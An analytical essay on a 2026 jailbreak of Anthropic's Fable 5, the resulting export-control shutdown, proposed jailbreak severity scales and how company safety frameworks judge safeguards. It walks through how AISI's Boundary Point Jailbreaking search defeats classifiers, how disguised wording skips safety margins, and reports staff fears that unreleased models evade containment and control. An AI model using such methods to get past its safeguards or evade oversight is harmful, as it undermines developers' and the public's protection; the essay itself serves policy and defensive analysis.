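A developer can switch off a closed model after release, unlike an open-weight one. Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after releasing it, because the US government had responded to a report of a jailbreak by placing export controls on the model. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict an AI model. Much of the debate that followed was about how much a single jailbreak proves about whether a model's safeguards are adequate.

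### Nineteen days offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. The Anthropic system card reports that Mythos 5 scored far higher than Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier public model, on tests such as exploit development (writing code that takes advantage of a software flaw). Fable's classifiers passed the cybersecurity requests they detected to Opus 4.8, so Fable scored about the same as Opus 4.8 on those tests. The public was therefore using a model with Mythos-level cyber abilities, and only the safeguards prevented people from using those abilities.

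Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that their prompts got Fable to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alarmed the administration, which was also worried about Chinese access to Mythos.

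On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the letter required a licence before Anthropic could export either model or give any foreign person access to it, even inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

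Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the decision. eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts* reports that Anthropic met officials in Washington and that some export-control experts argued the government had no legal authority for the order. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with an additional classifier.

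### What the officials and Anthropic argued

An administration official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, possibly within a few weeks. CNAS adds that the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, and that the administration described the source of the report as a "highly credible trusted partner".

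The official's position is coherent. If a model can find and exploit flaws better than nearly any human expert, a known jailbreak has to be treated as dangerous until someone establishes how much it lets users do. A few weeks without the model may do less harm than one successful attack on a government network. The argument also applied only temporarily, because the same jailbreak would do less harm once the networks were better defended.

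The order did not fit the argument very well, though, because on its face it restricted only foreigners, and a jailbreak works equally well for an American. Officials also had at most three days after the release to conclude that Anthropic was being slow. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Both accounts could be true, since officials may have asked for a pause while Anthropic thought that what they had told it did not justify one.

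In its defence, Anthropic said that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards before release without finding a universal jailbreak. The reported technique was narrow, meaning it unlocked one specific behaviour, and other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. Anthropic argued that if governments recalled models over findings like this, they would essentially halt all new releases by every leading developer. The company did accept that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

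### What Amazon's report could prove

Amazon's researchers got Fable to do something that its classifiers were supposed to block. Anthropic had already said at launch that full resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible. It claimed only that the safeguards kept attackers from getting cyber abilities they could not find elsewhere. To refute that claim, a jailbreak would have to deliver such an ability.

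Anthropic therefore gave the same tasks to other models. It reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, could also write the exploit demonstration. These results are also sound existence proofs, and they show that the answers Amazon's researchers obtained gave attackers nothing they could not already get from other models.

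Anthropic said that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but the comparisons it published cover the flaws in Amazon's report, and none involves software in which weaker models fail to find the flaws. The comparisons therefore do not show what the technique could have found in harder software. Anthropic had described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a specific body of code and fix any flaws, and that request is the same whether the flaws are obvious or so deep that only a handful of experts could find them. One deep flaw found through the bypass would have vindicated the officials, but the question would have stayed open if the bypass had found only easy ones, however many.

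The exploit code also complicates Anthropic's account. In its 12 June statement, the company mentioned only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and it included the demonstration in its 30 June account. Anthropic called all of this routine defensive work, but after the model's return it published a list that included exploit development among the things Fable's classifiers should block.

Security professionals mostly sided with Anthropic. They often write such demonstrations, called proofs of concept, to understand a flaw before fixing it. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read a copy of Amazon's findings and said the prompts were designed to support defensive work. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who organised the open letter, spoke to technical staff involved and said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. Axios reports that Anthropic had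 brought in a leading bug hunter to assess Amazon's concerns, so the company had commissioned at least some of the outside opinion.

### Thousands of hours of testing

The thousands of hours of testing included work by the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff. IntelliNews' *Anthropic releases public version of its most powerful AI model* reports that one part, an outside bounty programme, ran for more than 1,000 hours and also found no universal jailbreak.

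Suppose, generously, that every hour of testing had the same independent chance of producing a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, 1,000 hours without a success would put an upper bound on the rate of about one per 330 hours. Ten people of similar skill working full time could still find one within a week. If testing had run for 3,000 hours without a success, they could need about two and a half weeks. Either result would be an improvement on systems that an expert could break in ten minutes, but a government's hacking unit could easily do that much work.

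According to CNAS, the system card said that AISI had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable within hours, and within days had extended it to agentic work, in which the model carries out a task over many steps. Anthropic nonetheless maintained on 30 June that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak. Both statements can be true if AISI's method worked on too few kinds of task to count as universal. But Anthropic's statement is less reassuring than it sounds, because an attacker who wants help with one long intrusion may not need a method that also works for everything else.

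When a closed model refuses a prompt, the attacker cannot tell how close the attempt came to succeeding. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, AISI's automated technique from February, solves this problem. The attacker starts with a batch of harmful prompts that the system blocks and adds random distortions to the text until some of them get through. The share that gets through becomes a score. The attacker then tries different attack text, keeps whatever raises the score, and gradually removes the distortions. By the end, the attack text gets the undistorted prompts past the safeguards, and it often works on prompts outside the original batch.

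A search like this produces many blocked requests, so a developer that watches for them may catch it. This is one reason for Anthropic to back up its classifiers with monitoring. For Fable, Anthropic began to require 30-day retention of customers' data so that it could investigate jailbreaks, a change it said had real downsides with customers.

If the government meant that any known bypass justified a recall, Anthropic had good reason to predict a halt to all releases, because AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested by December 2025. A rule that safeguards must be impossible to bypass would be even harder to satisfy, because no test could show that a model complied. However, the official who spoke to Axios had also cited the state of the government's own defences, so the rule may have been narrower than Anthropic feared. Even if every developer would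 fail a standard, that is a reason to reject it only if the models are worth the risk of releasing them.

### The safety margin

Anthropic expected some jailbreaks to succeed and tried to keep them from reaching anything dangerous. It set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, creating a buffer it calls a safety margin. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests within this margin, such as finding simple flaws. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable reported by 30 June as minor.

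Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What Fable's classifiers should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, penetration testing, finding flaws that other available models cannot | Block, until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
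| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as the safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, fixing known flaws | Allow, apart from mistakes |

To illustrate how the margin works, suppose a hypothetical classifier gives each request a danger score. Scores for harmless requests are normally distributed around 0 and scores for harmful ones around 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. The developer can block everything above 2, or use a wider margin and block everything above 1.

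| | Block above 2 | Block above 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless requests blocked | 2.3% | 16% |
| Harmful requests that get through | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| The same, with a disguise that lowers the score by 1.5 | 31% | 7% |
| The same, with a disguise that lowers the score by 4 | 98% | 84% |

The wider margin blocks seven times as many harmless requests, but it stops most attacks that use the weaker disguise. It does little against a disguise that makes a harmful request look like an ordinary one, because the classifier then has no sign of harm to detect. An attacker can use clever wording to skip the margin, although Anthropic's diagrams, which place requests on a line from benign to harmful, make it seem that the attacker must cross all of it to reach the dangerous end. The margin is useful against partial failures, but the certified radius around a picture assumes a limit on how much an attacker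 changes the picture, and no such limit applies to how an attacker words a request.

Whether the safeguards are adequate also depends on whether Anthropic has correctly defined what counts as high-risk. It treats finding easy flaws as low-risk and finding deep ones as high-risk, but a classifier that reads only the request often can't predict which kind the model will find. A classifier that reads the answer can do better, although it would have to assess whether other models could have found the same flaw.

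The margin meant more blocked requests for users. IntelliNews reports that Fable's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions at launch, and that Anthropic considered them stricter than ideal. The production classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues described in January had refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. A session may contain many requests, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but Fable's safeguards were much more intrusive.

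The margin was widest in biology, where Anthropic blocked almost every query at launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Fable could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user significant uplift. Harmless and harmful work are also hard to tell apart. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, for example, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic chose to release Fable with a crude classifier, so that people in other fields could use the model, rather than hold it back for weeks or months while building a more precise one.

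On 7 August, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. It rewrote the rules that define forbidden content, asked experts to comment and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, Fable then handed about 85% fewer biology queries to a weaker model. Assuming that the new classifier isn't missing harmful requests, roughly that share of the earlier handoffs had been unnecessary by Anthropic's later standard. People asking about symptoms or laboratory results now mostly get an answer from Fable. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so professional biologists cannot yet use Fable for much of their research.

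Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. It gave no figure for this or for how well the classifier resists jailbreaks, so readers cannot weigh the 85%, which measures what users gained, against any loss of protection. A better classifier can reduce both false positives and missed harmful requests, as Anthropic says this one did. But a lower false positive rate is not evidence of that, because making the classifier less strict would also lower the rate.

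The change is still a partial exception to Herley's ratchet, in which security measures accumulate because no observation justifies removing one. A year without attacks could not have given Anthropic a reason to loosen the classifier, but false positives did, because they are observable and users complain about them.

### Over 99% of one technique

Fable 5 returned with a new cyber classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks the specific technique described in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, the model may give information, but in too little detail to help an attacker.

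The 99% figure covers one technique, which Anthropic trained the classifier to recognise. A high figure was therefore expected, and a low one would have meant that the repair had failed. By the rule of three, about 300 varied trials without a failure would be enough to support 99%. Anthropic did not publish the number of trials or say how much it had varied the wording, which is the first thing an attacker would change. The defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also scored well against known attacks.

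The figure is almost no evidence about other techniques. One way to estimate how many exist is the method biologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose two teams search separately for narrow jailbreaks, and one finds 20 while the other finds 15. If three are on both lists, the second team has found 15% of the first team's jailbreaks, so its own 15 are probably about 15% of the total, which would be around 100. The teams have found 32 between them, leaving about 68 unknown. A classifier that blocks one technique perfectly reduces the number that work from 100 to 99. The true total is likely to be higher than 100, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones.

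Anthropic could make an estimate like this from the reports it receives through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. When Fable returned, the company opened a programme there for researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks. If most reports described methods that Anthropic already knew, that would be encouraging, but a steady flow of new ones would mean that many remained undiscovered.

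The broader evidence came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Department of Commerce. CAISI tested both the original and the new safeguards and, in Anthropic's words, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI had no obvious reason to flatter the company, since it belongs to the department that had issued the order. Its verdict also covered the original safeguards, which Amazon's researchers had got past, and this suggests that CAISI did not regard the bypass as a serious failure. But Anthropic's summary leaves out how long CAISI searched, what methods it used and what it found. Without those details, outsiders can't estimate *d*, the chance that the search would have found a serious hole.

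The FAR.AI test that Fable withstood in July came with a proposed minimum standard for every leading developer. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) defines a set of popular jailbreak techniques and systematic ways of combining them, and proposes that models should largely resist the attacks that a cheap automated search of these combinations can find. Developers can meet the standard with defences that their competitors have already described publicly. A government could use a standard like this to decide on a recall, since a model either meets it or doesn't. But meeting it would show only that a model resists cheap attacks, and officials would want to know more than that about a model as capable as Mythos.

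Moussouris had said in June that any fix would make Fable less useful to defenders. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In September, it relaxed the rules. The system card for the next version, Fable 5.1, says that the model will allow vulnerability discovery in source code, which is close to what Amazon's researchers had needed a jailbreak to get. The decision suggests that Anthropic believed its own claim that the behaviour was low-risk, though it adds no new evidence about the June report.

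### A scale for jailbreaks

In June, the government and Anthropic had no agreed way to rate how severe a jailbreak was. Anthropic proposed one when Fable returned, and began drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out that they modelled it on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security engineers use to rate software flaws.

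The draft Anthropic published, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | Available tools can already do the same | Expert-level results, or much faster work for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
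| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Takes skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Anthropic describes the scale as logarithmic "in spirit". On a logarithmic scale, each extra point multiplies the risk, so adding scores amounts to multiplying risks. This makes sense because a jailbreak that ten times as many people can use and that helps each of them ten times as much is a hundred times worse. Multiplication also explains why, if the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however public or easy it is, since the product would still be zero.

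The total sets a minimum level, which an assessor may raise but not lower. Anthropic gives three examples of when an assessor might raise it: the jailbreak exploits something so basic to the model that a repair will take a long time, it becomes more dangerous in combination with other known jailbreaks, or a single output is severe enough to matter by itself, such as a critical and previously unknown flaw in widely used software. The third example corrects a weakness in Anthropic's argument from June, which relied heavily on the technique being narrow, because a method that works only once can still do great damage if it produces a way into millions of computers.

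Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw would have been serious then, when by assumption no other tool could find it. Today the same jailbreak, producing the same model behaviour, is CJS-0 because every security scanner detects Log4Shell and the capability gain is therefore zero.

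Measuring jailbreaks against current tools is sensible for deciding which to fix first, but it has the same drawback as OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open models. The scale measures how much danger a jailbreak adds, not how much already exists. Open-weight models are only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity, so a jailbreak rated critical this winter could be rated informational by next summer even though nobody is any safer.

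### Telling a harmless counterexample from a damaging one

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak scores zero for capability gain and is CJS-0. An official could reply that the assessor should score what the technique *can* produce, not just what it produced for Amazon. The question in the draft is how far a successful jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, which could be read either way.

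This difference determines the outcome of the case. On the official's reading, an assessor who gives a jailbreak a zero has to make another universal claim, that nobody could use it to get anything more dangerous. This claim is narrower than the claim that the safeguards as a whole are adequate, because it concerns one technique, and a tester could learn a good deal in a few days by trying that technique on progressively harder software. But the assessor would again be relying on a search that found nothing. A high score is easier to justify because one dangerous output is enough.

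First scores can also be too low because methods improve. AISI's jailbreak of Fable worked only for single exchanges at first, and days later it worked for long agentic tasks. CNAS proposed a scale of its own on 26 June, four days before Anthropic's announcement, and it would record exactly this change:

| What an assessor wants to know | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How dangerous is what the attacker gets? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
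| How many kinds of request does it work for? | Breadth | Universality |
| Does it hold up over long agentic work? | No separate axis | Depth |
| How much effort does an attack still take? | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis |
| How many people can get hold of it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

Adding depth to Anthropic's draft would be worthwhile because a serious intrusion takes many steps. Some of the axes are fairly easy to measure. For example, FAR.AI counted how many of five fields of misuse each universal jailbreak worked in. Capability gain is the hardest axis to score, but it matters most because it is the only one that can end the assessment.

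It therefore matters a great deal who does the scoring. The developer knows its model best and can test a technique within hours, but it loses money and users if the score is high. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, by Gleave and co-authors, reports that developers contest how severe a finding is, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and give no guarantee that they will act. Gleave makes this criticism even though he leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these developers before release. The rule that an assessor may only raise a score offers little protection, because a developer that wants a low rating can give a zero for capability gain at the start.

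CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency collect reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, try it on models from across the industry, and judge its severity before anyone decided on a response. Anthropic made the comparison with other companies' models itself after the order, and an agency could have made it before. But government assessors have interests too. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic when the Commerce Department acted, and an agency that fears blame for an attack will tend to give high scores. It would probably be best for CAISI to set the capability score and publish its reasons, with the developer supplying access and the evidence for its side. Outsiders could then see whether a score of zero came from three days of trying hard targets or from a quick look at the original report.

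Anthropic said it would use the scale to decide how quickly to respond. It promised to begin deploying preliminary protections against the worst jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks, as soon as it had confirmed their severity. It also promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and to report significant jailbreaks to the government quickly.

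As Ferreira describes it, the grading system that the Frontier Model Forum proposed in November largely overlaps with three of the axes in Anthropic's draft. The Forum represents the developers, so the companies are still writing the scale officials would use to judge their models.

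## How company safety frameworks word the two tests

In June, officials and Anthropic had no agreed standard for judging Fable's safeguards, although Anthropic and its main competitors all publish safety frameworks. Each company needs one test for when a model requires stronger safeguards and another for when those safeguards are good enough. The table shows how four of the companies word these tests, mostly for chemical and biological weapons. The first row uses the policy Anthropic put into effect in July 2026. Most of the wording for the other three comes from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which METR updated in December 2025.

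| Company | What triggers safeguards | What counts as enough | Who decides, and on what evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | The model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make weapons that could cause a catastrophe | A "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause one | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, from a Risk Report |
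| OpenAI | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with the tools of 2021 | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | The company's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group, from reports on capabilities and safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Help to attackers with low or medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | A safety case that the company finds "adequate" | A "corporate governance body", from the safety case |
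| xAI | Results on benchmarks for malicious use and loss of control | Answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries | The company, from the same kind of benchmark |

OpenAI's capability trigger specifies a kind of person, a task and a baseline for comparison. Experts may disagree about whether a model meets it, but they can design a trial that would provide evidence. The phrase "sufficiently minimize" in the safeguards test leaves open which attackers count, how long the safeguards must hold and how much risk may remain. Google DeepMind's trigger is less specific because it depends on expected harm, and estimating that requires a guess about how many people will attempt an attack.

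More detail does not always make the first test easier to apply. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the most detailed in its policy. One way to reach it is for AI to double the rate of progress. If computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, together they give a ninefold increase. Doubling the rate would fit two years of that progress into one, giving an 81-fold increase.

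On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, concludes with some uncertainty that this model has not met it. Both statements can be true, because Anthropic's definition covers expected as well as observed progress. But other parts of the policy apply only to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses this threshold, and it is unclear whether a forecast about future models makes any current model highly capable.

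### A number for harmful answers

xAI's limit of 1 in 20 comes from its August 2025 framework. In December 2025, METR still counted xAI among the few companies that rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, although xAI describes its thresholds and metrics as ones it "may utilize".

Like Astra's refusal rate, this number measures how a model responds to one set of questions. It doesn't measure how much effort an attacker would need or how much harm an answer could do, and it depends on which questions are in the set. A model that fails because it answers 10 of 100 restricted queries (10%) would pass if the tester added 150 crude queries that it always refuses, which would lower the rate to 4%.

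Still, xAI's is the only second test in the table that a company could clearly fail on a measured result. A company that measured 8% would have to fix the model, change the limit or explain why it was going ahead anyway. A company whose test is whether it has "sufficiently minimized" a risk could claim to have passed no matter what it measured.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's second test used to come with a promise, made in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". In February 2026, the company rewrote the policy to separate its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The "strong argument" in the table is now one of those recommendations.

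Anthropic promises to keep its own protections against known chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as those it introduced with Opus 4, including classifiers at least as robust as its first ones. This promise is easier to check than a "strong argument" because testers can run the same attacks on the old and new classifiers. But attackers have improved since 2025, so classifiers that only matched the old ones would give less protection now than the old ones gave then.

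Anthropic said it rewrote its policy partly because its thresholds were ambiguous and governments had been slow to act on AI safety. It also said that the protections its old policy implied for more capable models might be impossible for one company to provide. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of security for model weights, and it describes the highest, meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its own higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose. It also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

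Critics say that the rewrite weakened Anthropic's commitments, and on the central point they are right. The earlier versions that GovAI describes required a pause if adequate mitigations were not ready. The current policy requires a delay in only two situations, both involving highly capable models:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
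- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of that kind. It must then match their overall reduction in risk, and delay until it does.

These conditions will seldom hold. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that leading American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart", so clear evidence of a lasting lead will be rare. The other commitment lapses if a single competitor is careless. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider" pausing.

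Anthropic had made a similar change before the rewrite, when it dropped a promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, had already criticised that decision. All three write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about advanced AI, though they speak only for themselves.

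The best defence of the rewrite is that a company under competitive pressure might break a promise to stop, and that an honest account of its plans is more useful than a broken promise. Anthropic now has to publish its view of the remaining risk and explain why the benefits justify it. If it relies heavily on the argument that competitors would impose similar risks anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both approve. These requirements make the company more open, but they do not replace the old requirement to stop if it failed the second test.

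Anthropic has since slowed down voluntarily. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve alignment and make the weights harder to steal. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that it also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei described the training delay as a precaution, not a response to an incident, and said it could last longer if the company was not satisfied by January.

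The delay shows that a company can be cautious without a binding rule. But outsiders cannot tell what would satisfy Anthropic in January. Amodei proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, but Anthropic itself will try a wait of 14 days.

### Acting before the evidence is in

No company can show conclusively that its safeguards are adequate, so companies have looked for rules that work under uncertainty. One rule is to apply safeguards as soon as a developer cannot rule out a capability. Anthropic adopted this rule in October 2024, when it began requiring a positive case that a model was far from a threshold. It had previously relied on tests specified in advance but worried that these could miss new risks.

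Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework similarly set an "alert threshold" on its tests, meant to warn the company before a model reached a critical level. Collman and colleagues object that this assumes the warning will always come in time.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the rule suits capabilities better than safeguards. Suppose that applying unnecessary classifiers loses 1 unit of value by making a model less useful, holding a model back loses 20, and releasing a dangerous model without adequate protection loses 100. If the classifiers work, they are worth applying once the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1%. If the model is known to be dangerous, holding it back is worthwhile only once the chance that the safeguards are inadequate exceeds 20%. A developer can act on a slight suspicion that a model has a dangerous capability, but it needs a much better estimate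 of how good its safeguards are.

The answer also depends on whose losses count. A developer that would bear only a tenth of the harm, but the whole loss from holding the model back, would compare a loss of 10 with a loss of 20. It would release the model even if it were certain that the safeguards were inadequate.

### Who has to make the case

A developer that bears the burden of proof must make its case before releasing a model, so inconclusive evidence holds up the release. If critics bear the burden instead, the release goes ahead until they show that something is wrong. METR found that all 12 companies with frameworks described safeguards for deployment, but only nine set conditions for halting deployment plans and eight for halting development. Without such conditions, a developer can accept the burden of proof in principle but face no consequences for failing to meet it.

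Anthropic's policies once listed the controls that each safety level required. Auditors can easily check a list, but a company could have every control on it and still be unsafe. Anthropic found lists too rigid for future models and now prefers to specify what a developer should argue and which attackers the argument must cover. It concedes that one party's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

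Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report gives an idea of what such an argument looks like. It makes eight main claims about the danger that the company's own models might act against its wishes, including that harm from known misalignment is unlikely to be great and that the company's analysis of threats is sufficient. It then lists ways the case could fail, such as models having "stronger covert capabilities than we believe". A critic can see which claim to challenge, as in Clymer and colleagues' safety case. Anthropic's policy does not specify how weak a claim must be before the company has to change its plans.

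### Attack cost and remaining risk

None of the four companies requires its safeguards to be impossible to circumvent. Anthropic asks for a strong case that its measures are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent" through jailbreaking. Under that wording, a jailbreak that works only once, or that the company blocks within a day, would not necessarily count as a failure.

More serious threats require safeguards that hold against more capable attackers. For known chemical and biological weapons, the argument that safeguards are adequate has to cover individuals and relatively small teams. For novel weapons, even well-resourced groups should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably, and Anthropic suggests security close to RAND's fourth level. For automated AI research, the argument should also cover top-tier states and malicious insiders, and controls should restrict everyone at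 the company "up to and including the company's CEO". The 2025 standard for Opus 4 did not cover sophisticated insiders. Anthropic recommends the stricter standard for automated AI research to the industry but does not promise to meet it alone.

Anthropic's policy does not define "difficult" with a number. The company could apply the word to the seven hours that AISI's expert needed for one system, or only to a much longer time, without contradicting the policy. A framework could instead require that no team of five skilled testers find a universal jailbreak within 200 hours. That limit would be somewhat arbitrary, but everyone would know when the safeguards had failed to meet it.

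### Approval that expires

A developer can also treat approval as temporary. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones. It must publish an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has analysed, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. It has also promised to maintain the safeguards described in the reports or to report noteworthy changes.

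Most of these dates depend on the calendar or on the model's capabilities. A safeguard can also become inadequate without any change to the model, if someone publishes a new attack or a software setting turns the classifiers off. Anthropic would have to report a noteworthy lapse, usually in its next Risk Report, but its policy does not list which discoveries would immediately suspend an approval.

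Such a list would not be hard to write. For example, Anthropic's forecast of how often a public universal jailbreak would be available for Opus 4 could have been a condition of approval. If such a jailbreak had worked for more than 18 days in any 90-day period, the upper end of the forecast, Anthropic would have had to restrict access to the model until it made a new case. Anthropic would have easily met this condition up to February 2026.

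### Judges from outside

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Both work for a company that loses money when it holds a model back. Roughly once a year, Anthropic also has an outside party check whether it followed its main procedures, but not whether it reached the right conclusions.

Anthropic's policy provides for outside reviewers who judge the reasoning in its Risk Reports. They must not have a financial interest in Anthropic and should not depend entirely on companies like it for their income. They see the report with almost nothing removed and publish their comments, and the company asks them to finish within 30 days. But a review is compulsory only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, or if a report covers a highly capable model and its public version leaves out so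 much that outsiders cannot judge the report's conclusions.

In October 2026, Anthropic went further than this minimum, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun to give a team from METR access like that of employees. It said it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. It also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but its other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

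Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), one of two assessments METR published on 5 November. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Much of that material was open to several interpretations, so even readers who trust METR's honesty cannot check how it weighed the evidence.

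The other assessment shows why access is still valuable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR, an outside body, had seen private evidence and publicly disagreed with Anthropic on part of the question. It still had no power to stop a release, and both assessments concerned automated research, not how well classifiers resist jailbreaks.

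### What staff told Axios

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said that many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be released safely, and that these models are difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want to stop training new models.

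OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI's framework already reflects a similar concern by requiring safeguards during development for a model that reaches the Critical level.

The sources are anonymous employees who could be wrong, and their doubts are mostly about models evading control rather than people misusing them. But if the developer bears the burden of proof, nobody has to show that these employees are right. The company should not release the model until it has made a case that answers their doubts. Neither company has released the models in question, so on the evidence so far, both are acting as though they bear the burden, whether or not their frameworks require it.

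### Do the frameworks imply too much confidence?

Collman and colleagues think the frameworks are much too confident. They compare AI development to crossing a minefield, where a developer has to avoid the mines it can detect, get better at detecting mines, and allow for the ones it cannot detect yet. They found that most frameworks were attempts to avoid the dangers developers can detect, and largely made no allowance for those they cannot detect yet.

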